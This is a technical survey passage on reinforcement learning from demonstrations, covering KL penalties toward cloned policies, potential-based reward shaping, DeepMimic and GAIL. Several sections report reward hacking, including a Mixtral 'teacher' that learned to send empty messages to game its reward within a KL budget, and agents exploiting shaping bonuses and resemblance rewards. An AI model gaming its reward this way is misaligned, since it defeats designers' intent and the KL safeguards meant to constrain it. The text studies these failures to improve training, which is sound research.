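The theorem assumes that the demonstrator's return is already within $\varepsilon/2$ of the best possible, so the guarantee is about learning faster with a good demonstrator and is of little use for overtaking a poor one. It applies to problems with a finite number of states or a suitable linear structure, and to algorithms that explore systematically. Because the formula contains large powers of $H$ and $S$, it is more useful for understanding how demonstrations help than for predicting results on a particular task.

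The same paper extends the result to a reward learned from human preferences between pairs of attempts. This extension requires enough demonstrations that plain cloning does about as well if the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state. The extra training can help when the demonstrator acts partly at random and is slightly suboptimal.

### A clone that is most certain where it has no data

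The bound above uses the clone's average error over the demonstrator's states. But during training the agent also visits other states, where the clone can be badly wrong. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* that typical neural clones are both wrong and very confident in those states.

For continuous actions, a policy usually outputs the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of a normal distribution. The divergence from the agent's distribution to the reference distribution, with mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$, is

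$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu - \mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

Suppose the agent's mean is 0.5 away from the clone's and the agent's standard deviation is 0.1. If the clone's standard deviation $\sigma_0$ is 0.5, the divergence is about 1.6. If $\sigma_0$ is 0.01, the divergence is about 1,300. The gradient that pulls the agent's action towards the clone's also grows as $1/\sigma_0^2$, so an overconfident clone can outweigh the reward.

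Rudner and colleagues measured this overconfidence on the simulated hand tasks of Rajeswaran and colleagues. When they cloned demonstrations of opening a door, the clone's variance was small near the recorded paths and fell almost to zero away from them. The clone therefore constrained the agent most strongly in states the demonstrations did not cover. They also trained agents to stay close to a clone whose average actions achieved 60% of the best return, changing only the clone's variance. As the variance shrank, the gradients grew and the agents learned less well.

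To fix this, they modeled the demonstrator with a Gaussian process, a statistical method whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training data. This makes the penalty strong near the demonstrations and weak elsewhere. On the door task, with 25 demonstrations and a reward only for success, the agent reached a 90% success rate within 100,000 steps. AWAC, a leading method that keeps the policy close to the data without explicitly modeling the demonstrator, needed four times as many steps.

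A further comparison isolated the effect of the uncertainty estimates. The agents' reference policies had different variances but the same average actions, which succeeded about 80% of the time. With variances from standard neural methods, the agents succeeded at most 20% of the time and eventually got worse. With the variance from the Gaussian process, success approached 100%. The neural reference policies already had a minimum variance of about 0.01, so a minimum alone did not fix the problem, and neither did ensembles.

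The remedy adds computation. With 15,000 recorded steps, a round of training on a running task took 46.5 seconds, instead of 12 without it. With 1,000 steps it took 16 seconds, and on that task a single demonstration worked as well as 15. The tasks were all simulated. Rudner and colleagues say that learning from images in particular needs better models.

### Close to the clone, far from the demonstrator

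The Gaussian process helps by leaving the agent free in situations the demonstrations don't cover. This freedom is desirable if the reward is reliable, but Cohen and colleagues argue that it makes the penalty an unreliable safeguard if the reward is not.

A policy can be close to a good clone and still be far from the demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator never deletes a certain file, but the clone gives deletion a probability of 1%. The divergence from demonstrator to clone is only $\ln(1/0.99) \approx 0.01$, so the clone is an excellent copy by the standard of cloning. An agent that deletes the file 10% of the time has a divergence of 0.14 from the clone, but its divergence from the demonstrator is infinite because the demonstrator never deletes the file.

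Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every program that could explain the demonstrations and gives shorter ones more weight. For any program that describes the demonstrator, there is another that behaves identically until some event occurs for the first time and then maximizes the reward. If the event has never occurred, both programs fit the demonstrations equally well. If the second program is 20 bits longer, its weight is at least $2^{-20}$, or about one millionth, of the first one's.

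That small weight is enough to let an agent under a KL constraint switch to the reward-maximizing behaviour when the event occurs, at a divergence of about 20 bits, or 14 in the natural-logarithm units used above. The switch adds this divergence only once, however long the agent continues to act afterwards. The extra program is short if the event and the reward are simple, and the bound does not depend on the demonstrator's good character.

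More demonstrations help surprisingly little, because they remove an opportunity only when they contain the event in question, and there is always another fairly simple event that is unprecedented. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has never happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

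They looked for a similar effect in the language model Mixtral. One copy of the model played a teacher and another played a student, and the teacher received a higher reward the more positive the student's replies were. An empty reply counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward. The teacher could diverge from the original model by a total of 10 or 20 units per 256-token conversation.

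With a budget of 20, the teacher learned to send only empty messages. The first few used much of the budget, but after those the original model also predicted empty messages, so sending more used almost none. With a budget of 10, the teacher shifted in the same direction but couldn't make every message empty. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the original teacher over the budget-20 teacher 88.7% of the time and over the budget-10 teacher 84.7% of the time.

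A divergence of 10 corresponds to a probability of roughly one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would stay silent in response to a student's remarks, so the agent probably diverged more from real people than from the model of them. Longer conversations did not weaken the effect, because more of the conversation came after the initial divergence. Anyone who limits divergence should therefore consider the total for an episode, since behaviour can change completely even when the average per token is low.

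The experiment supports only part of the theorem. Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator, and the silence was unhelpful rather than dangerous. The theorem also requires that high rewards generally go with simple strategies, which the experiment doesn't show because silence is itself a simple behaviour. The theorem shows that a reward-maximizing policy exists that stays close to the imitator, but whether training finds it depends on the agent's abilities. A tight enough limit would still exclude that policy, but it would also exclude many improvements.

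Cohen and colleagues show that limiting total variation distance, another common measure, is worse than limiting KL divergence. Total variation distance adds up the differences in probability between the agent's policy and the reference policy. Under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the flawed reward, even if the reference policy is the demonstrator rather than a clone. A limit on KL divergence at least guarantees that the agent never does anything the reference policy never does.

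The proposed solution is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible explanations of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns it. If one explanation gives an action a probability of 20%, another 5% and a third zero, the action gets zero. The remaining probability goes to asking the demonstrator for help. As long as the true explanation is in the set, the agent's divergence from this imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so limiting divergence from the imitator also limits divergence from the demonstrator.

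In unfamiliar states, this imitator and Rudner's overconfident clone both give most actions almost no probability. The clone puts nearly all its probability on one arbitrary action, whereas the imitator defers to a person. The agent therefore needs someone available, although the probability that it asks for help tends to zero over time. Nobody yet knows how to approximate such an imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues also accept that excluding behaviour no demonstrator might show could rule out some of the best strategies along with the dangerous ones.

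## Shaping rewards from demonstrations without changing the best policy

A penalty for departing from a clone changes the training objective for as long as it applies. A bonus for reaching states the demonstrator reached can make the agent stop doing the task altogether if we add it carelessly, even though it may look milder than the penalty because it only points the agent in a promising direction.

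### A bonus that never runs out

Suppose an agent starts in room A. One door leads from A to room B, and another leads from B to the goal, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The demonstrator walked from A through B to the goal. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this route has a return of 0.9, because the reward comes on the second step.

Suppose we now add a bonus of 1 for every visit to B. The direct route earns $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$. An agent that keeps moving between A and B collects the bonus on every second step, which is worth $1 + 0.81 + 0.81^2 + \dots = 1/(1 - 0.81) \approx 5.26$, so the best policy never goes to the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm had the same problem in 1998 with an agent learning to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly.

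Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several such failures to the form of the added reward. Their alternative, potential-based shaping, starts from a potential function $\Phi(s)$, which gives each state a number for how promising it is. The agent then receives the discounted change in potential at each step, on top of the task reward:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

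Let B have a potential of 1, and A and the goal a potential of 0. Entering B from A now adds 0.9 to the reward, and leaving B subtracts 1. The penalty comes one step later, so it is discounted, and a full loop is worth $0.9 - 0.9 \times 1 = 0$. The direct route is worth $0.9 + 0.9 \times (1 - 1) = 0.9$, the same as without shaping.

### Why the ranking of policies stays the same

The cancellation works for any path. Each state along the way adds its potential when the agent enters it and subtracts the same discounted amount when the agent leaves. Only the two ends remain:

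$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the final state has a potential of zero, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$. If the episode never ends, $\gamma^T$ shrinks towards zero and the total is the same, provided the potential is bounded. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

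Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of added reward will change the best policy in some environment. Such a reward may still be harmless in a particular task, but we would have to know the task's rewards and transitions to be sure.

The proof holds only if the shaping reward uses the same discount factor as the agent's return. Suppose B has a potential of 10 and we leave $\gamma$ out of the formula, so that entering B adds 10 to the reward and leaving it subtracts 10. Discounting makes each loss slightly smaller than the gain before it. The loop is then worth 5.26 and the direct route 1.9, the same as with the plain bonus.

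The potential must also be zero wherever an episode ends. If a trapdoor in room A ended the episode without a reward but had a potential of 2, falling through it would earn $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$, more than the goal is worth, and no later step would subtract the potential. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that the requirement applies even to episodes that a time limit cuts short. It matters for flawed demonstrations because a recording that stops in the wrong place can easily give that place a high potential.

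Müller and Kudenko cite a 2012 proof that the guarantee still holds when the potential changes during training, so methods can learn the potential while the agent practises.

### A first guess at the values

Potential-based shaping turns out to be a way of choosing an agent's initial value estimates. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two Q-learning agents. One starts with estimates $Q(s,a)$ and receives the shaping reward. The other receives no shaping, but its estimates start at $Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)$. If both have the same experience, the temporal-difference error of the first is

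$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

and that of the second is

$$r + \gamma\max_{a'}\left[Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')\right] - \left[Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)\right]$$

Since $\Phi(s')$ is the same for every action, we can take it out of the maximum, and the two expressions are equal. The agents therefore make identical updates, and their estimates always differ by $\Phi(s)$. Because this difference is the same for every action in a state, both agents behave identically if they choose actions by comparing values, as almost all value-based agents do. The result extends to other temporal-difference methods, but not to potentials that change during training.

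For an agent that stores its values in a table, Wiewiora recommends initializing the table to $\Phi$. This is hard to do with a neural network, but a shaping reward can use any function of the state. Schaal tried initializing a value function from five recordings and saw no benefit. Shaping need not have this problem, because the potential can be any rough measure of progress and doesn't require estimating future rewards from a few examples.

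In the ten-choice task, if the potential is 0.1 for each choice that matches a correct recording and $\gamma = 1$, the agent receives 0.1 immediately for each of the first nine matches. On the final step, it receives the task reward of 1 minus the accumulated potential of 0.9, which is 0.1. Shaping thus provides the step-by-step rewards that the task lacks.

If the recording contains a mistake, the agent first learns to copy it. The last step then subtracts the 0.9 the agent had gained, so the attempt earns 0 in total, and the value estimates along the recorded path fall until they no longer guide the agent along it. How long the agent then takes to find the error depends on how it explores. But the corrected sequence is still worth 1 and the faithful copy 0, so the agent earns more by correcting the mistake.

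A bad potential can still slow learning. Wiewiora points out that when an agent has to find a goal and its initial values are too low, the search time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If the initial values are too high, the time grows only polynomially, at least in environments without randomness.

### Potentials that depend on the action

A potential over states doesn't tell the agent what the demonstrator did there. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore extended shaping to potentials that depend on the action too:

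$$F = \gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$$

They presented this as advice that does not change the optimal policy. Wu, Mozifian and Shkurti (2020), in *Shaping Rewards for Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations using Generative Models*, write that such potentials are not guaranteed to preserve it. The two claims are compatible because they concern different rules for choosing actions.

The sum along a path is now $-\Phi(s_0,a_0)$, which depends on the agent's first action. The learned values are therefore too low by $\Phi(s,a)$, and by different amounts for different actions. Suppose the demonstrator's action is worth 1.0 and has a potential of 0.5, while the alternative is worth 0.8 and has a potential of 0. The agent learns values of 0.5 and 0.8. If it takes the action with the higher learned value, it picks the wrong one, and it does so because the demonstrator recommended the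 other. The corrected rule adds the potential back before comparing:

$$\pi^*(s) = \arg\max_a\left[\tilde{Q}^*(s,a) + \Phi(s,a)\right]$$

Here $\tilde{Q}^*$ is the best values under the shaped reward. The agent now compares 1.0 with 0.8 and chooses correctly. The guarantee holds only with this rule. At the start of training, when both learned values are zero, the agent compares 0.5 with 0 and so follows the demonstrator.

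Wiewiora and colleagues also gave a version that looks back, subtracting the potential of the previous state and action, divided by $\gamma$, from that of the current pair. From any step onwards, the shaping rewards then sum to a value that depends only on what the agent has already done, so the choice of action needs no correction. The potential must still be zero at the end of the episode.

### Turning recordings into a potential

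*Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping* (Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2015) gives a state-action pair a high potential if the demonstrator took the same action in a similar state. The potential is flat far from the demonstrated states and gives no guidance there, so the similarity measure determines how widely each demonstration guides the agent.

In *Mapping Instructions and Visual Observations to Actions with Reinforcement Learning*, Misra, Langford and Artzi (2017) used a simplified version to train an agent that follows written instructions to move blocks around a board. The agent sees the board through a camera and has 81 possible actions, and a task takes about 15 steps. Their potential is 1 if the nearest demonstrated state is within about one block's width and the agent takes the action demonstrated there. Otherwise it is slightly negative. A separate shaping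 term rewards progress towards the goal position. The table gives the mean distance from the correct final position, in block widths, for the best of three runs.

| Training | Error |
|---|---|
| Both shaping terms, starting from a clone | 3.60 |
| Without the demonstration term | 3.74 |
| Without starting from a clone | 3.78 |
| Without the progress term | 4.33 |
| Cloning only | 4.65 |
| Without the demonstration term or the clone | 5.45 |
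| Doing nothing | 5.95 |
| Plain reward for being near the goal | 8.36 |

The demonstration term adds little if the agent already starts from a policy cloned from demonstrations, but the agent needs at least one of them. Most of the benefit remained when only an eighth of the training examples had full demonstrations. Replacing the task reward with a plain distance reward left the blocks further from their targets than if the agent had done nothing.

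These results don't test the guarantee, however, because Misra and colleagues trained the agent to maximize the immediate reward at each step rather than the total. The agent then can't affect the previous step's potential, so the shaping term in effect rewards it for taking the demonstrated action. They acknowledge that safe shaping applies only to total reward. When they trained with the total reward and the same shaping terms, the error was 5.57, which they attribute to the larger amount of data this kind of training needs.

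Suay, Brys and colleagues (2016), in *Learning from Demonstration for Shaping through Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer a reward function from the demonstrations and then build a changing potential from it. If the inferred reward is wrong, using it as a potential can only misdirect the agent's search, whereas using it directly would train the agent for the wrong task.

Wu and colleagues wanted potentials for robots, whose states are too complex for a simple similarity measure. They trained two kinds of generative model on demonstrated state-action pairs. The first, a normalizing flow, estimates how probable a pair is under the demonstrations, and the logarithm of this estimate is the potential. The second, a generative adversarial network, uses one network to produce fake pairs and another, the discriminator, which is trained to score real pairs above fake ones and whose score is the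 potential. The learner was TD3, an actor-critic algorithm similar to DDPG, and its actor maximized the critic's value plus the potential, following the corrected rule.

In simulation, a robot arm had to insert a peg into a hole or carry an object to a target, with a reward of −1 at every step until it succeeded. TD3 by itself never found the goal, and a policy cloned from the demonstrations succeeded only from some starting positions. Both kinds of shaping solved the tasks, although the adversarial version failed in one of five runs.

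Wu and colleagues then used deliberately bad demonstrations in a two-dimensional version of the peg task. The demonstrations lifted the peg much too high, and some pushed it away from the best path at points that the path has to cross. Both shaped agents still found the best policy. When a cloning term replaced shaping, the agent settled on a worse path if the term's weight was too high relative to the task reward. Shaping also needs tuning. If the generative model is too sharply peaked around the recorded data, the agent can get stuck near that data, even though shaping in theory leaves the best policy unchanged.

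### Demonstrations without actions

A potential over states can be computed without the demonstrator's actions. *D-Shape* (Wang, Warnell and Stone, 2023) uses a single state-only demonstration. At each step, the agent receives the next demonstrated state as a goal, and the potential is the negative of the agent's distance to that goal. The agent's state includes the goal, so this is still an ordinary potential over states. The task reward doesn't depend on the goal, so the best action is the same whichever goal the agent has. D-Shape also trains with a version of hindsight experience replay.

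Wang and colleagues tested D-Shape on empty grids with sides of 10, 20 and 30 squares, in which the agent had to get from one corner to the opposite one. They recorded one perfect demonstration and three that ended in the wrong place, up to 6 steps from the goal on the smaller grids and up to 12 on the largest. D-Shape reached the best possible return with all four. With the perfect demonstration, it also learned faster than plain Q-learning and than an adapted version of the method of Brys and colleagues. Most of the gain came from shaping and the rest from hindsight replay.

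A comparison with an ordinary bonus was less decisive. When the agent received the negative distance to the demonstrated state as a plain reward, it also learned the best policy from all four demonstrations, only more slowly. It failed to learn the best policy when the researchers made this reward 25 times larger. A carefully weighted bonus can therefore be harmless in practice, but the potential form removes the need to find a safe weight. The grids were also easy, since they had no obstacles and the wrong goals were fairly close to the right one.

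In *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data*, Malysheva, Kudenko and Shpilman (2020) used online videos as demonstrations to train a simulated two-legged body with muscles, from a 2017 competition, to run as fast as possible. They marked the knees and feet by hand in four frames per half step, and the potential rose as the simulated body's parts got closer to the marked positions. A video of a human runner worked better than videos of a cartoon character and a video-game character. After 12 hours of training, the shaped agent ran twice as fast as a strong agent trained without demonstrations, and it was still clearly ahead after 24 hours.

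They also tried a poor demonstrator, a simulated runner that had trained for only 12 hours. After 12 hours of its own training, the agent shaped by this runner's demonstrations was only about as good as one without demonstrations, but after 20 hours it performed more than twice as well as the runner. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which tests shaping on humanoid walking, likewise notes that the speed-up from reference motions depends strongly on their quality.

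### Scale and offset

An agent can learn at very different speeds with two potentials that rank all states identically. Müller and Kudenko found that if all estimates start at $Q_0$, the first time an agent tries an action, that action's estimate rises only if the shaped reward exceeds $(1-\gamma)Q_0$. When every ordinary step has a task reward of −1, the shaped reward for even a step in the right direction may fall short of this threshold, and the agent learns to avoid that step.

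Making the potential larger does not always help. Suppose the goal has a reward of 1, all other rewards are 0, and the agent's value estimates start at 0. If the state next to the goal has a potential of 5, the step into the goal earns $1 - 5 = -4$, because the goal's potential must be zero. When the agent first reaches the goal, it therefore lowers its estimate of the action that got it there. The potential has to stay between 0 and 1 to avoid this.

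An offset works better. If $r$ is the task reward for an ordinary step, we add the same constant to the potential of every state except those that end an episode:

$$\Phi_b(s) = \Phi(s) + \frac{b}{\gamma - 1}, \qquad b = (1-\gamma)Q_0 - r$$

This raises the reward of every ordinary step by $b$, which cancels the mismatch. The result is still a potential, so the best policy doesn't change. On a 25-by-25 grid with a reward only at the goal, the agent learned the best route within 250,000 steps only when the offset matched its initial estimates.

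However, with a reward of −1 per step, $\gamma = 0.95$ and initial estimates of 0, the offset is −20. Any step that ends an episode then gets a reward of about 20, even if the episode ended because time ran out. In some runs the agent learned the route quickly, but in others it kept returning to a square where a time limit had once ended an episode. In theory it would eventually recover in those runs, but it didn't within the experiment.

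The offset also mattered for neural networks. In Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley, and the agent receives a reward of −1 per step. The agent solved this task reliably only with $b = 0$ or $b = 1$, and $b = 1$ worked best, as the formula predicts. In Cart Pole, where the agent receives +1 for each step that a pole stays up, every positive $b$ ruined learning.

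Small improvements can also earn a negative shaping reward, because discounting outweighs the gain. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a current potential of 0.5, this happens when a step raises the potential by less than about 0.005. A potential based on smooth similarity to a recording could therefore penalize a robot for approaching the demonstrated path in very small steps. Müller and Kudenko recommend potentials that grow exponentially. With the right offset, the smallest improvement that earns a positive shaping reward is then the same everywhere. They designed all their potentials by hand, but the same arithmetic applies to potentials from demonstrations.

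### A faulty reward stays faulty

Shaping doesn't change the ranking of policies, so every exploit keeps its rank. In the ten-choice task with the buggy reward, shaping changes the returns of the exploit and the intended solution by the same amount. The agent may take longer to find the exploit because the potential first leads it along the recording, but shaping doesn't stop the agent from using the exploit once it finds it.

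Wu and colleagues saw a mild version of this on a physical robot arm. With shaping from a near-optimal path, the arm learned to insert a peg in about 200 attempts, while TD3 alone never found the hole. Performance then dropped because the reward favoured speed, so the arm began to straighten its path and the peg hit the holder more often. They suggest adding a penalty for contact to the task reward. A permanent reward for staying near the demonstrated path might also have worked, but it would have changed which policy was best.

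## Rewarding resemblance to demonstrations

Designers sometimes want demonstrations to change which policy is best, because they would not accept the one that earns the most task reward. *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) notes that simulated characters rewarded only for moving forward often develop a lopsided gait with needless limb movements. Potential-based shaping can't fix this because it doesn't change how the odd gait ranks against other policies. Designers can add penalties for effort or hard impacts, but these take a lot of insight to choose and often improve the movement only modestly. Simulators make the problem worse because their physics is approximate, so an agent can come to rely on movements that no real body could perform.

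A recording of a person walking shows at least one way of moving that is possible and natural. An imitation reward scores the agent on how closely its motion resembles the recording. Unlike shaping, this reward permanently changes the objective.

### Following a recorded movement

DeepMimic trains simulated characters to reproduce clips that mostly last between half a second and five seconds. Most clips are motion capture of people, while a simulated dinosaur and a dragon learn from animations that artists drew by hand. The clips contain only poses, so the agent has to find suitable actions by reinforcement learning. Its reward at each step is

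$$r = 0.7\, r^I + 0.3\, r^G$$

where $r^I$ is the imitation reward and $r^G$ the task reward, for instance for hitting a target. The imitation reward compares the character with the pose in the clip at the same moment, and the agent's state includes how far through the clip it should be. Four terms make up the imitation reward, each between 0 and 1:

| Term | Weight | Error $e$ | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
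| Pose | 0.65 | Angle of each joint, in radians | $\exp(-2\sum e^2)$ |
| Velocity | 0.10 | Rotation speed of each joint | $\exp(-0.1\sum e^2)$ |
| End-effectors | 0.15 | Position of each hand and foot, in metres | $\exp(-40\sum e^2)$ |
| Centre of mass | 0.10 | Position, in metres | $\exp(-10\,e^2)$ |

The simulated person has 12 joints. If each is off by 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, the squared errors sum to 0.12 and the pose reward is $e^{-0.24} \approx 0.79$. If each is off by 0.5 radians, the sum is 3 and the reward is $e^{-6} \approx 0.002$. Reducing all the errors from 0.5 to 0.4 radians raises the reward only to about 0.02, so the reward gives very little guidance when the simulated person is far from the recorded pose.

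This makes it important where episodes start and end. DeepMimic starts each episode from a random moment in the clip, a use of demonstrated states that other methods share. It usually ends the episode when a part such as the torso or head touches the ground, and the character earns nothing for the remaining time. Peng and colleagues removed each of these in turn and measured the return as a fraction of the maximum:

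| Movement | Full method | Fixed starting state | No early termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.730 | 0.379 |
| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.717 | 0.355 |
| Spin kick | 0.848 | 0.858 | 0.358 |
| Walk | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.974 |

Most of these figures come from a single training run, although the researchers report consistent behaviour across runs. Without early termination, characters could learn to fall over and mime the movement on the ground.

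The backflip with a fixed starting state is more worrying because its score looks fine. The character made a small backward hop and stayed upright instead of flipping, yet it earned 92% of the full method's return, probably because a backflip clip contains a lot of crouching and landing. An agent can therefore exploit a resemblance reward just as it can exploit a task reward.

### What the imitation reward gains and costs

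To separate the effects of the two rewards, Peng and colleagues trained characters to hit a target with a spin kick or a thrown ball. They tested each policy 100 times.

| Task | Both rewards | Imitation only | Task only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick the target | 99% | 19% | 55% |
| Throw a ball at the target | 75% | 5% | 93% |

Copying a fixed clip was not enough for either task because the targets moved around. Adding the imitation reward to the task reward made success much more likely in the kicking task, but lowered the success rate by 18 percentage points in the throwing task. The character trained without the clip had learned to run to the target with the ball in its hand, which satisfied the task reward better than throwing did. The designers wanted a throw, so they would presumably prefer the character that learned from the clip, despite its lower success rate.

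Characters trained with the imitation reward could still adapt their movements. One learned from a clip of someone landing on flat ground to jump down from a two-metre ledge, and another learned from a clip of someone walking straight ahead to make the turns needed to follow a winding beam. But a heavy simulated robot trained with a clip of walking on flat ground climbed irregular stairs awkwardly, and the researchers suspect that the clip was partly the cause.

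The designers choose the weights by hand, and these determine how far the agent may depart from the recording. In the ten-choice task, suppose the task reward has weight $1-\lambda$ and the agent also gets $\lambda/10$ for each choice that matches the recording. If the recording contains one mistake, copying it exactly earns $\lambda$. Correcting the mistake earns $0.9\lambda + (1-\lambda) = 1 - 0.1\lambda$, so the agent corrects it if $\lambda$ is below about 0.91.

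If the bug that pays 2 for taking the fourth action ten times is also present, and the recording never uses this action, the exploit earns $2(1-\lambda)$. This is less than the corrected sequence earns when $\lambda$ is above about 0.53, so any weight between 0.53 and 0.91 makes the intended solution the best policy. But if the exploit pays 20, no choice of $\lambda$ gives the right behaviour, because ruling out the exploit takes a weight above 0.95, and at that weight the agent copies the mistake.

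### A discriminator that supplies the reward

DeepMimic needs a hand-designed measure of similarity and a clip synchronised with the agent. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) replaced both with a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the demonstrator's. The method, GAIL, rewards the agent for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's.

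Let $D(s,a)$ be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a state-action pair came from the demonstrator $\pi_E$. Training alternates between two steps. The discriminator changes to increase

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\ln D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\ln(1 - D(s,a))]$$

and the agent then trains for a while on the reward $-\ln(1 - D(s,a))$. Ho and Ermon label the two sources the other way round, but the reward comes out the same.

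With unlimited data, the best discriminator outputs $\rho_E/(\rho_E + \rho_\pi)$, where $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$ are the occupancy measures of the demonstrator and the agent. The reward is then

$$-\ln(1-D) = \ln\left(1 + \frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)}\right)$$

In the ten-choice task, a perfect demonstrator makes the right third choice, after two right ones, 64 times as often as an agent that plays at random. The random agent therefore gets a reward of $\ln 65 \approx 4.2$ for that choice. Once the agent makes it as often as the demonstrator, the reward falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Choices that the demonstrator never makes get no reward. The reward is highest for choices the agent makes too rarely compared with the demonstrator, so it changes as the agent improves.

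This constant adjustment matters because the reward is never negative. In the two-room example from the discussion of shaping, the demonstrator walks from A through B to the goal. Suppose each demonstrated step earns 0.69 and walking back from B to A earns nothing. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the direct route is worth $0.69 \times 1.9 \approx 1.3$, but walking back and forth forever is worth about 3.6. If the discriminator did not change, the agent would never reach the goal. But when the discriminator trains on the looping agent, only the demonstrator takes the step from B to the goal, so the reward for that step rises steeply. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), whose title names reward bias as a problem of such methods, notes that the rewards GAIL learns might not correspond to any true reward, although they can still be used to match the demonstrator's occupancy measure.

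Ho and Ermon prove that, up to a constant, the discriminator's best score equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures. This divergence is the sum of each measure's KL divergence from their average. It is zero only if the agent visits the same states and takes the same actions as often as the demonstrator. With few recordings, an exact match would be a bad target, because the agent would have to avoid every situation the recordings happen to leave out. A neural discriminator partly avoids this problem by treating similar situations alike.

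Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) was tested on nine simulated control tasks, with demonstrations from agents that had trained on the true reward. On the harder tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance, even with very few demonstrations. It matched the demonstrator exactly on a humanoid running task, where behavioral cloning never exceeded 60%. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one simple reaching task. GAIL's main drawback is that it needed about as much practice as the demonstrators had needed to learn from the true reward.

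GAIL suffers less from compounding errors than cloning does, because the agent trains in the states it reaches itself. If it drifts off course, it gets less reward and learns to avoid drifting. But like cloning, GAIL is limited to the demonstrator's level of performance, because its objective rewards only matching the demonstrator.

### Adding the task back

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning for Diverse Visuomotor Skills*, combined GAIL's reward with a task reward to train a simulated robot arm that sees through a camera:

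$$r = \lambda\, r_{\text{GAIL}} + (1-\lambda)\, r_{\text{task}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.5$$

The task reward changed only between stages, such as reaching, lifting and stacking a block. The researchers found this easier to define and less likely to cause odd behaviour than a reward for every bit of progress. They recorded 30 demonstrations per task, which took less than half an hour.

The six tasks were lifting a block, stacking two blocks, clearing two blocks off a table, clearing away a toy car and a box, pouring small spheres from a mug, and sorting toy planes and cars into boxes. The researchers also trained agents on the task reward alone and on the imitation reward alone. All three versions began some episodes in demonstrated states, so the comparison isolates the effect of the reward.

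The mixed reward gave the best final result on every task except block lifting, where the task reward alone did equally well. Lifting is short enough that an agent can find the reward by moving randomly. Imitation alone beat the task reward alone only on pouring, where movements that look like the demonstrator's are usually good enough. The trained agents also outperformed the people who had recorded the demonstrations. Even they found pouring hard, because they steered the arm with a handheld controller.

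The two rewards can conflict, as they did in the block-clearing task. The agent with only the task reward learned faster at first, but the mixed agent later overtook it by finding a strategy that no human operator had used, even though the imitation reward favoured theirs. Giving imitation half the weight therefore did not hold the agent at the demonstrator's level. On the stacking task, any $\lambda$ from 0.3 to 0.7 worked well, so the weight did not need precise tuning. This range won't carry over directly to other tasks, because the effect of $\lambda$ also depends on the scale of the two rewards.

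### What the discriminator should see

A discriminator can learn any difference between the agent and the demonstrator, even one that has nothing to do with the task. A person steering a robot arm may pause or jerk in ways that a network never would. If the discriminator can recognize the agent from its arm movements, it can assign everything the agent does a probability of, say, 1% of coming from the demonstrator. A good attempt and a bad one then both get a reward of about 0.01 per step, so the agent can't learn which is better.

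Zhu and colleagues found that information about the arm led the discriminator to rely on irrelevant features, so they removed the arm's state from its input and left only the positions of the objects and their distances from the gripper. In the stacking task, agents trained this way learned to stack, while agents whose discriminator also received the arm's state learned only to lift. Including the actions in the discriminator's input made little difference, so the demonstrations could in principle come from a different body, such as a person's hand.

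Selecting these features requires knowing the task well, though the exact choice mattered little in their experiments. Hiding too much from the discriminator can also be harmful. In later work on simulated characters, a character held a fixed pose on the ground when it should have been rolling, because the discriminator received two consecutive poses but not the velocities.

The researchers also ran two of the policies on a physical arm without further training. The arm lifted a block in 64% of 25 attempts and stacked one block on another in 35% of 20. The researchers attribute the failures to differences between simulation and reality, which demonstrations from a simulated arm don't remove. For example, the real foam blocks bounced and deformed, while the simulated blocks were rigid.

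### Learning from a single poor attempt

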